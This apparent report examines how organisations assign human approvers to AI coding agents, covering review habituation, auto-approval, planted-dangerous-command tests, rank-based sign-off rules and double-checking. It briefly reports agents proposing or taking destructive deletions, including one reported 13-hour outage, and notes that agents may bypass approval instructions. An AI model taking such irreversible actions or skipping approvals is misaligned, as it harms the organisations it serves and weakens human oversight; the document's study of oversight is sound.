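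One indicator of quality is how often teams revert, or undo, changes they have already merged. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes Sarkar's comparison of 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that did not. Merges rose by 39%, and reverts did not rise significantly. But these figures cover whole organisations, so they do not measure whether teams reverted more of the changes that experienced developers accepted. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody noticed.

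A high acceptance rate is not reliable evidence of good judgment. In the Cursor data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, although most designers presumably know less about code. They may have asked for simpler things or been less able to find a reason to refuse.

### Better instructions or easier tasks

Experienced developers may accept more of an agent's proposals because their instructions lead to better ones. Suppose a second-year engineer tells a retailer's agent to fix the orders database, and it proposes to delete everything and restore last night's backup, which would lose any orders placed since. The head of engineering instead tells it to build a new database beside the old one and keep both until the orders match. If both check equally carefully, the engineer should refuse his proposal and the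 head of engineering can reasonably approve hers. Her higher acceptance rate would then come from her instructions.

Sarkar found some evidence of this. Developers who asked the agent for a plan before any code had higher acceptance rates, and experienced developers asked for plans more often. But 6.6 more years of experience raised the chance of a planning message by only 1.6 percentage points, so planning is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

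Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. An AI model read each session and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. The rating is separate from rank, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. The agent typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, meaning that the model judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. For people of intermediate or higher expertise, the figure was 28% to 33%, even when Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month.

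The comparison is somewhat circular because both ratings came from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. A user saying the work was good also counted as evidence of success. Among sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Managers who expressed satisfaction without checking the work would raise that rate.

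*Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) also suggests that experienced people get better work from agents. It compares 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 developers made using agents. Those from less experienced developers had a 31% lower acceptance rate, drew 4.52 times as many review comments and stayed open 5.16 times as long. Reviewers apparently found more to object to in them, though part of the gap may come from bias against junior authors.

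Instructions affect these records so strongly because the person who accepts an agent's work is usually the one who asked for it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. In about 93% of the accepted ones, the person who merged the work had also given the agent the task. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes another collection, in which a single developer read, fixed and merged the agent's code in 78.9% of cases.

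In companies, the person who approves an agent's work is often not the person who instructed it. If the second-year engineer instructs the agent and the head approves, her skill at giving instructions does not improve the proposals she sees. She also does not know exactly what he asked for unless the screen shows it. Findings about people who approve their own agent's work may therefore not apply to her.

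Experienced people may also give agents easier work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. The developers found agents suitable for straightforward, repetitive tasks but did not use them for complex tasks or core business logic. They planned the work and supervised the agent, though they did not always read its code. The study had no junior group, so it cannot show that these habits come with experience. If they do, a high acceptance rate among experienced developers may partly result from their giving agents easier tasks.

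When an organisation sends its most dangerous proposals to its most senior people, they no longer choose the tasks they review, as they do with their own agents. The head of engineering may accept nearly everything from her own agent because she asks it only for tests and documentation. Her approval rate for that work would be a poor guide to how she handles a request to delete a database.

### Standing within a project

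Cynthia and colleagues compared core developers with peripheral ones. They counted how many of a project's pull requests each developer had written or reviewed, and classed the top fifth as core. Core developers in this sense have experience of the project and some informal authority, but "core" is not a job title.

| Pull requests by agents | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
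| Accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Edited by a developer before acceptance | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Passed all automated checks before the merge | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged without any automated check | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The two groups accepted the agents' work at similar rates, but core developers edited more of it before accepting it. They also wrote more comments on the pull requests they discussed, a median of 3.6 compared with 2.0 for the other group. The difference in comments was statistically significant but small.

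The content of the comments also differed a little. Among core developers, 24.9% of sampled comments were about things that did not work, compared with 18.3% among peripheral developers. Core developers often suggested another way of solving the problem, while peripheral developers more often suggested reorganising the code. Audit managers and seniors differ in a similar way, but the overall difference in types of comment between core and peripheral developers could be due to chance.

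Automated checks are weaker evidence of a developer's care than they seem, because GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, starts them automatically when someone adds code to a project that has set them up. A merge without checks may therefore mean that the project had none, not that the developer skipped them. Ignoring a failed check is better evidence of how careful a developer is. In one case, a peripheral developer told the agent several times that tests were failing and then accepted the work with two checks still failing.

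Core developers also gave agents slightly different work. Documentation and testing made up 42.7% of their accepted pull requests, compared with less than 40% for peripheral developers, who asked for more bug fixes. Core developers commented and edited more, although their tasks were probably no harder, so these records contain no evidence that high standing makes people check less. The records also don't show whether core developers caught more faults, because nobody established which pull requests were faulty.

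### From approving to watching

People's approval habits change as they use an agent more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 on Anthropic's records of Claude Code. New users switched on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. People who had used the agent about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

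These figures measure familiarity with one agent, so a new user could have 30 years in the field or be in their first job. Anthropic's data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report appeared must have averaged about five a day, so the most familiar users were also unusually heavy users. They may have trusted agents more from the start, and people who disliked the results may have stopped using the agent.

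At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, so Anthropic suggests that part of the rise in auto-approval came from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. It also mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements in the agent.

The rise in interruptions suggests that many familiar users kept supervising the agent, but by watching it and stepping in rather than approving each action in advance. Some of the additional interruptions may merely replace refusals, because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt it. Watching is a much weaker safeguard than approval against an action as quick and irreversible as deleting the retailer's database.

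Auto-approval also distorts approval logs. An organisation's most experienced users might refuse an unusually large share of the requests they see because they have told the agent not to ask about routine ones. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Approval rates leave out everything that happens in such sessions.

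### Habituation or justified trust

Auto-approval shows how often people choose not to review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people's reviewing changes as they do more of it. It compared the first and second halves of the reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents on GitHub in 2025. The 11,429 reviews covered pull requests by several agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Like Anthropic's data, they measure familiarity with agents but not rank.

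Reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the first half and 36.8% in the second. About 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by how many the reviewer had already done, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last.

With an approval rate of about 30%, the other 70% of reviews include both requests for changes and comments without a decision, which GitHub also allows. In the first tenth, reviewers asked for changes 11.2% of the time, which leaves about 61% of reviews that contained only comments. By the last tenth, requests for changes had fallen to 5.6% and comment-only reviews to 52%. Most of the additional approvals therefore replaced comment-only reviews rather than requests for changes.

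The reviewers also made fewer comments on particular lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Yu and colleagues think this supports habituation as the explanation, because people who had rational grounds for more trust would still inspect the code as closely. They also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments.

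Fewer comments are weaker evidence of less careful reading than they seem, because a reviewer who approves a pull request usually has less to say about it than one who wants changes. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. Among reviewers whose approval rate hardly changed, comments did not fall, which fits this explanation. Better code would also reduce comments. A decline in comments on code of equal quality would be better evidence, but the researchers had no measure of quality. They acknowledge this, and note that all four of the agents they analysed separately received updates in 2025.

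A change in a reviewer's approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing the quality of the proposals. Suppose 30 of an agent's first 100 proposals are faulty, and a reviewer rejects half of the faulty ones and a tenth of the sound ones, so she approves 78. Her approval rate could later rise by the same amount either because the agent makes fewer faulty proposals or because she misses more of the faulty ones.

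| | At first | Later, if the agent improves | Later, if she checks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals per 100 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| False-refusal rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Approval rate | 78% | 82% | 82% |
| Faulty proposals approved per 100 | 15 | 10 | 19 |

The approval rate is 82% both when the agent has improved and a third fewer faults get through, and when the approver has become careless and about a quarter more get through.

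Yu and colleagues tried to rule out some other causes. The pull requests stayed about the same size, so reviewers were not simply getting smaller ones, although size does not show whether code is sound. The researchers also compared the agents' code with code written by people for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved the agents' code less often than people's code (30.7% compared with 37.8%), but by June they approved it about ten percentage points more often. If reviewers had become less strict in general, both rates would have risen, but the rate for people's code fell.

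That comparison could reflect better agents as well as growing trust. The human-written code may also have changed. If developers gave more of the easy work to agents, the pull requests they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve.

Yu and colleagues' best argument against the explanation that the agents improved is that approvals followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than they followed the date. If the agents had improved for everyone at once, the date should have mattered more. But the number of reviews and the date rise together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had done no more than about 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Reviewers who dealt with more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but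 it would also happen if all three agents had improved.

The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The most likely cause is a growing backlog, which could itself reduce the attention each pull request gets.

The rise in approvals among these reviewers is well established, but it is unclear what causes it. Habituation remains a plausible explanation, especially since about a third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful. An organisation that sees the same rise should have someone re-examine a sample of recent approvals before concluding that its reviewers have become careless.

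### A dangerous command among harmless ones

In a test run by Anthropic, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so the right answer was to refuse, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

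The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The agent did not become safer within an hour, so justified trust cannot explain this difference as easily as it might explain the results of Yu and colleagues. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue or boredom could have contributed alongside habituation.

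The testers were probably also less careful than they would be at work, because they used an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues saw only a short description of each action but still refused 45% of forbidden requests. Those volunteers only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. Anthropic also published its result to support making an automated reviewer the default.

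Anthropic's results do not include the testers' ranks or years of experience, but the decline within a session matters for any comparison of ranks. Suppose the second-year engineer is asked to approve 60 commands in an afternoon and the head of engineering only three. If the head of engineering catches a dangerous command and the engineer misses one, that may be because it was his fifty-eighth request of the day. The retailer would learn little about the effect of rank until it gave both of them the same number of requests.

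Scrutiny also depends on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of these rejections are surely changes of mind about what to build, but users plainly do not approve everything automatically. The head might question a plan that begins with deleting the orders database, but approve the deletion as one command in a long series.

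### Comparisons that include rank

Two studies of work with AI include people of different rank. The first, the interview study *From Junior to Senior*, included ten seniors with at least five years' experience and at least one year in a senior, staff or lead role, and ten juniors with no more than a year's experience. The groups therefore differ in both rank and experience.

The juniors spent up to 30 minutes with Cursor's agent repairing an application that contained three bugs. Five fixed all three, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. The seniors did not attempt the task, so these results cannot show which group is better at it. The results also don't show how closely the juniors checked the agent's proposals, because the bugs were in the application and someone could fix all three by accepting whatever the agent suggested.

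The juniors' behaviour is more informative than their scores. One stopped the agent when it began making many irrelevant changes, because the repair needed only three lines. Another objected when the agent disabled a component, although disabling it was correct. Three rejected large changes because they refused to read so much code. In unfamiliar code, however, one junior trusted the agent more than their own judgement, and another could imagine "spamming the agent button" at work. Evidently some juniors are too suspicious of the agent and others too trusting, and an average of their approval rates could hide both habits.

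The seniors described giving agents detailed instructions and insisting on small changes that they could review. If they do what they say, part of their scrutiny takes place before the agent proposes anything, and an approval log would not record it. But some seniors may lack the skill to direct agents this way, and one said that juniors who began their careers with AI could be better at it.

In this small group, four of the ten juniors called themselves familiar or very familiar with agents, compared with two of the ten seniors. Comparing their approvals would therefore have mixed the effect of seniority with the effect of having used agents less. Some participants' employers also banned agents or limited them to approved tools, while others required staff to use them regularly, so two engineers of the same rank might approve very different things.

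The second study came close to a direct test. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft software engineers review the same four pieces of code. About 45% held one of the two lower grades, 31% were senior engineers and 24% were principal engineers or above. Three of the pieces had eight deliberately planted faults between them, and reviewers could comment on any line.

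That is nearly everything needed to compare catch rates by rank. But the researchers were studying how a code author's job title and use of AI affect ratings, and their published results do not include how many seeded faults the reviewers found, either by rank or overall. They mention that some reviewers left no comments even on faulty code, after which they required at least one comment per review. A count of the faults that each rank pointed out would be valuable, although the code was presented as a colleague's work and an engineer might examine an agent's request to run a command quite differently.

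Bias against junior authors lowered the ratings of their code by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. Stating that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. This does not show how the engineers who reviewed the code would judge an agent working alone, because a named human author remained responsible for each piece of code. Of these engineers, 97.8% also used AI to write code themselves.

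This familiarity with AI may explain the result. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment at a large Chinese technology company, in which Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. If an organisation's senior staff seldom use AI, they might therefore judge AI-assisted work more harshly, and the organisation might wrongly attribute this to their rank or higher standards.

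The job title of the person who started the agent could also affect approvals, because a proposal often carries that person's name. If the head of engineering asks an agent to repair a database, a second-year engineer who has to approve the proposal may judge it more favourably because of who requested it. A principal engineer might well do the same.

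## Deciding which actions need a senior approver

One rule is to send each of an agent's proposals to the lowest-ranked person who can both judge it and refuse it. This takes less of senior staff's time than sending the riskiest proposals to the most senior person available, which many organisations would do. No known study has tested the rule on agents' proposals. It is based on evidence that reviewers catch more problems when they know the field and have enough time. The effect of rank itself is uncertain.

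### From a list of actions to an approver

An organisation can choose approvers in five steps:

1. List the actions the agent can take and the system each one affects.
2. Rate each action by the damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Write down what an approver must know to judge it.
4. Write down what an approver must be allowed to do in order to refuse it.
5. Choose the lowest-ranked person who has both the knowledge and the authority.

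For the online retailer, the result might look like this.

| Proposed action | Possible damage | Can anyone undo it? | Approver must know | Refusing it means | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's error logs | Slight | Nothing to undo | – | – | None |
| Change how the shop ranks search results | A day of weaker sales | Yes | How customers search | The old ranking stays | Second-year engineer |
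| Refund 300 failed orders | Thousands of dollars | Rarely | Which orders really failed | Customers wait longer | Customer service supervisor |
| Delete the orders database and rebuild it from the backup | Half a day's orders | No | When the backup ran and what has arrived since | The shop stays offline | Leader of the database team |
| Email all customers about a suspected data leak | Lawsuits and lost customers | No | What leaked and what the law requires | The company may miss a legal deadline | Head of legal affairs |

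The second-year engineer knows when the backup runs, but he cannot keep the shop offline if the product manager objects. The head of engineering can, but she may still believe backups run every hour. The leader of the database team, who ranks between them, knows the backup schedule and has the authority to keep the shop offline.

The list has to name the target of an action because rebuilding a database is harmless if it is only a test copy. Even then, one type of command can cover very different actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated in May 2026, describes how Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy handles this. A developer can permanently allow a routine command, such as fetching a page of documentation. If a later command fits the same pattern but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for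 approval again.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on its effects outside the system. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations such as a contract or a sale. A retailer can correct a wrong price on its website within a minute, but may have to honour the orders customers placed in that minute.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, rated the requests to its own IT department before letting an agent handle them. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now need confirmation only from the employee who made them. Another 30%, such as correcting how data passes between two systems, need approval from a "qualified engineer". The agent does not carry out the remaining 10%, which include security changes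 and updates to live systems.

The required knowledge is most useful when written as a question the approver should be able to answer, such as "When did the backup run, and how many orders have arrived since?" If the requirement were "database expertise", the head of engineering could qualify based on work she did years ago. IMDA also warns that people who create software by describing it to an agent may lack the expertise to review the code.

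Sometimes nobody has both the knowledge to judge an action and the authority to refuse it. The organisation can give the knowledgeable person the right to refuse, give the missing facts to the person who already has that right, or bar the agent from taking the action. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first.

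### Authority to refuse and high rank

An organisation can give someone the authority to refuse without promoting them. The retailer could adopt a rule that the second-year engineer may refuse any irreversible action on the orders database, and that only the head of engineering may overrule him. He would then be the lowest-ranked person able both to judge the deletion and to refuse it.

Approving an action may require more seniority than refusing it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent permissions they do not have themselves. If the second-year engineer is not allowed to delete the live database, he should not be able to approve the agent's request to delete it. He can still be allowed to refuse, which would stop a faulty proposal before it takes up the team leader's time.

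European law also requires competence and authority, not high rank. The EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. When a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people with the necessary training and authority must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

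Neither requirement applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026 but postponed them in July, partly because the necessary technical standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. An agent that repairs a retailer's database would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants usually would.

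EU data-protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation cannot avoid these limits by having an employee pass on the machine's result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), cites European guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the AEPD asks whether the reviewer has the authority or an assigned task that allows them to change it. A junior employee could therefore qualify, and seniority might not be enough for a director who does not understand the case.

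Giving approvers the authority to refuse an action is not enough if they are afraid to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in 2025 that fear of consequences or deference to a system can discourage people from overriding it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the supervisor's example was Poland's employment service, where advisers worked with an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising the same report, adds that operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions. If the product manager influences the second-year engineer's next pay rise, the engineer may be reluctant to refuse an action even with a written right to do so.

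### Reasons to choose someone more senior

Some problems call for more than refusing a single proposal. If the agent has proposed three bad rebuilds in a week, someone should stop it from working on the database. The database team's leader may not be able to do that if another department owns the project, but the head of engineering could.

Senior people may also know of consequences that aren't recorded in any log. Suppose a customer is suing the retailer, and the retailer's lawyers have told management to keep every order record. A database team that doesn't know this could check the deletion perfectly and still approve the destruction of evidence.

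The head of engineering can use this knowledge without approving every deletion, by banning deletions of order records until the lawsuit ends. Similarly, according to IMDA, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, decides before each month's payroll which employee records an agent may use and how much it may pay out in total. The system then blocks anything outside those limits. The drug company MSD applies senior judgment even earlier, by reviewing the most independent agents more strictly before deploying them.

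A senior approver can also make it clear who is responsible for the result, but the person responsible doesn't have to be the approver. At PwC Singapore, a named owner is responsible for how staff use an agent that drafts sections of internal reports, while users and subject specialists check and approve the drafts. The head of engineering could likewise be responsible for the retailer's agent without approving each of its actions.

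Other companies in IMDA's guidance also choose approvers mainly by the work they do. Recruiters and hiring managers make the final decisions when they use X0PA's recruitment agents, and designated reviewers at the Bank of Singapore approve an agent's memos on where clients' wealth came from. These are the companies' own accounts, and they contain no figures on how many faults the approvers catch.

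### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced a much broader rule based on rank, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to approve any AI-assisted changes (quoted in Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had asked engineers to attend a meeting about several outages of Amazon's shopping site, and the newspaper had seen a briefing note for it.

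Amazon says no such requirement existed. It told Fortune that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own statement, Amazon says the AI-related incident happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

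Later coverage did not settle the dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that someone had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a meeting document before the meeting. It also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" that included this friction. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the sign-off rule as fact, but it relied on the Financial Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

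Of the two reported measures, controlled friction selects changes for closer review based on what they affect. The sign-off rule instead depends on the engineer's seniority, so a junior engineer would need approval to correct a spelling mistake with AI, but a senior engineer could use AI to alter the checkout without approval.

Orosz suggests that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI too much, which would be a reason for senior review. But to catch the bad advice from the wiki, a senior engineer would have had to know that the page was outdated or ask where the advice came from. Neither Amazon's account nor the newspaper's shows how many faults senior engineers catch in AI-assisted changes.

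An earlier incident at Amazon resembles the retailer's case more closely. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted one service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. If Amazon is right, an organisation should check what its agent can delete before deciding who should approve deletions.

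### Forty requests in thirty minutes

A rule that sends all AI-assisted changes by junior staff to a senior engineer can use up her time. If eight engineers each submit five changes a day, she gets 40 requests a day. If she has 30 minutes a day to review them, she can spend 45 seconds on each. Sending her only the five most serious changes would give her six minutes for each.

The head of engineering could read a full log in 45 seconds but could hardly check anything outside it. Even with such a log, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved about a third of forbidden requests. If she had six minutes, she might open the backup and look for that morning's orders. Patent examiners grant more applications after promotion, and the most likely reason is also that they have less time for each case.

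The overloaded head would look careless in the approval log. Requests arrive throughout the day, but she reviews them between 5:30 and 6:00, so the log shows waits of several hours and then a burst of decisions. If she spends six minutes examining one worrying request before refusing it, she has 24 minutes left for the other 39, or about 37 seconds each. If she approves all 39, her approval rate is 97.5% and her median review time is about 37 seconds.

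IMDA advises organisations to track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because low rejection rates and short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping. The head would show both signs. Before blaming her or her rank, the retailer should divide the minutes she has for reviewing requests by the number she receives. It should still take the signs seriously, because someone with 45 seconds per request may really be rubber-stamping.

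Sending a proposal to a senior approver is worthwhile only if she is likely to catch more than the junior would. Leaving aside needless refusals, the expected saving per proposal is

share of proposals that are faulty × cost of a missed fault × (senior's catch rate − junior's catch rate)

Suppose 2% of proposed deletions are faulty and each missed fault costs $50,000. With six minutes per request, the head catches 70% of faulty deletions and the second-year engineer catches 40%. Sending a deletion to the head instead of the engineer saves an average of 0.02 × $50,000 × 0.3 = $300. If the head's time costs $150 an hour, six minutes cost $15. For an action whose faults cost only $500, the expected saving is $3, which is less than the cost of her time. If she has only 45 seconds and her catch rate falls to 30%, sending her a deletion whose faults cost $50,000 increases the expected loss by $100.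 These figures are invented, but an organisation could replace them with its own.

Someone still has to deal with the 35 less serious requests. If the retailer's requests divided as Dayos's did, 12 of the original 40 would need an engineer's approval, 24 would not, and staff would carry out the other four themselves. At two minutes each, the 12 approvals would take an engineer 24 minutes a day. The retailer's proportions might be quite different, since many of Dayos's requests are as simple as resetting a password.

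This arrangement also depends on correct ratings. If the agent describes the deletion as "rebuild orders database from backup", a poorly written sorting rule may rate it as routine, and the head will never see it. At Dayos, a designated reviewer checks a sample of the automatically handled requests every two weeks. The head could do the same with a few of the requests that no longer reach her, and raise the rating of any type of action that proves more dangerous than expected.

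Serious requests may also arrive when the head is unavailable. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the system cannot reach an approver. Refusing the deletion would protect the orders but keep the shop offline until she answers. The retailer therefore needs a deputy who also knows when the backup ran and has the authority to refuse.

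## Arranging the approval so that rank does not weaken it

Even an approver with the right knowledge and authority may check poorly if she assumes a colleague has already checked, or if nobody reviews her decisions. An organisation can change these conditions while keeping the same approver. The experiments on such changes did not compare people of different rank, so applying their results to senior approvers requires some inference.

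### One approver or two

Suppose the second-year engineer catches 60% of faulty proposals and the head of engineering would catch 50% on her own. If both check every proposal and their mistakes are unrelated, she catches half of the 40% he misses, and 20% of faults get through. More get through if either relies on the other.

| | Engineer catches | Head catches, of what remains | Faults that get through |
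|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 60% | – | 40% |
| Both check independently | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Head relies on the engineer's approval | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Each relies on the other | 40% | 20% | 48% |

In the last case, two approvals protect the retailer less than the engineer's approval alone would. The engineer checks less because the head will sign after him, and the head checks less because he has already signed.

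Some faults are hard for everyone, so two reviewers usually miss some of the same ones. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard. The engineer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while the head catches 80% and 20%. On average, they catch 60% and 50%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 20% of faults, but here both miss 29%, even if neither relies on the other. Pairing people who notice different things, as audit seniors and managers do, reduces this overlap.

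Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments that tested for it, with about 60 people each. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a letter E, a stand-in for looking for tumours in mammograms. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the letters in an average block of images, and pairs found 71%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6.

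In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine letters unmarked. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. They found 34% of the unmarked letters, while the first inspectors found 44% and people working alone found 36%, but these differences could be due to chance. Pairs still found far more than individuals did, so the second check kept much of its value.

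Other experiments found larger losses. In one that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, pairs monitored a simulated chemical plant at the same time and together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person alone.

A colleague's reputation may matter less than her visible record. In a simulated search for flaws in copper parts, second inspectors who were told that the first was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who were not, perhaps because all of them could see that the first inspector had missed a third of the flaws. But interviews with hospital staff about double-checking medicine doses found that people tended to defer to authority. If a second-year engineer sees the head's approval and has never seen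 her make a mistake, both her rank and her record give the engineer reason to check less carefully.

People can also loaf when a machine has already checked the work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent the same time and looked at nearly the whole board, so the students who followed the robot seem to have looked less attentively. An approval log would not show this difference in attention. A head of engineering could scroll through the whole log after an automated test has passed and still not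 notice the time of the backup.

Adding a second person does not always help catch a machine's mistakes. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes simulated flights in which an automated aid sometimes gave wrong instructions or failed to report a problem. The 48 two-person crews made as many errors as the 48 people who flew alone. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a head of engineering has other work.

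These results favour having each approver record a decision and a short reason before seeing the other's. The head could not then defer to the engineer, because he would not know whether she had approved. The same applies to a model's opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 study of people working with AI assistance, participants saw a model's output on questions where the model had low confidence, and when its answer was wrong, they adopted it more often than not. An approver has to see the agent's proposal, but the screen can hide the agent's verdict that the repair is safe until the approver has recorded her own.

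Adding a second approver takes time and leads to more refusals. If each approver refuses 5% of sound proposals and one refusal blocks a proposal, the pair could refuse nearly 10%. If 2% of the retailer's proposed deletions are faulty and a missed fault costs $50,000, an independent check by the head saves an average of $200 per deletion, for perhaps $15 of her time. Her check saves only $80 if she relies on the engineer, and it increases the expected loss by $80 if each relies on the other. For a change that anyone can reverse within a minute, even an independent second check may cost more than it saves.

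The two will sometimes disagree, and the head will usually win if they settle it in conversation. The retailer could instead let a refusal from either of them stand until someone answers the stated reason with evidence, such as a count of the orders placed since the backup.

### Answering for a decision

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar flight task to test whether people check an automated aid more carefully when they expect to answer for their work. People accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of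 the time, but not when they were accountable for their decisions.

Professionals may respond differently to being told they are accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits fly simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable regardless of what they were told double-checked the automation more. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Still, a head of engineering probably already knows that she will have to explain a lost database, so reminding her may add little.

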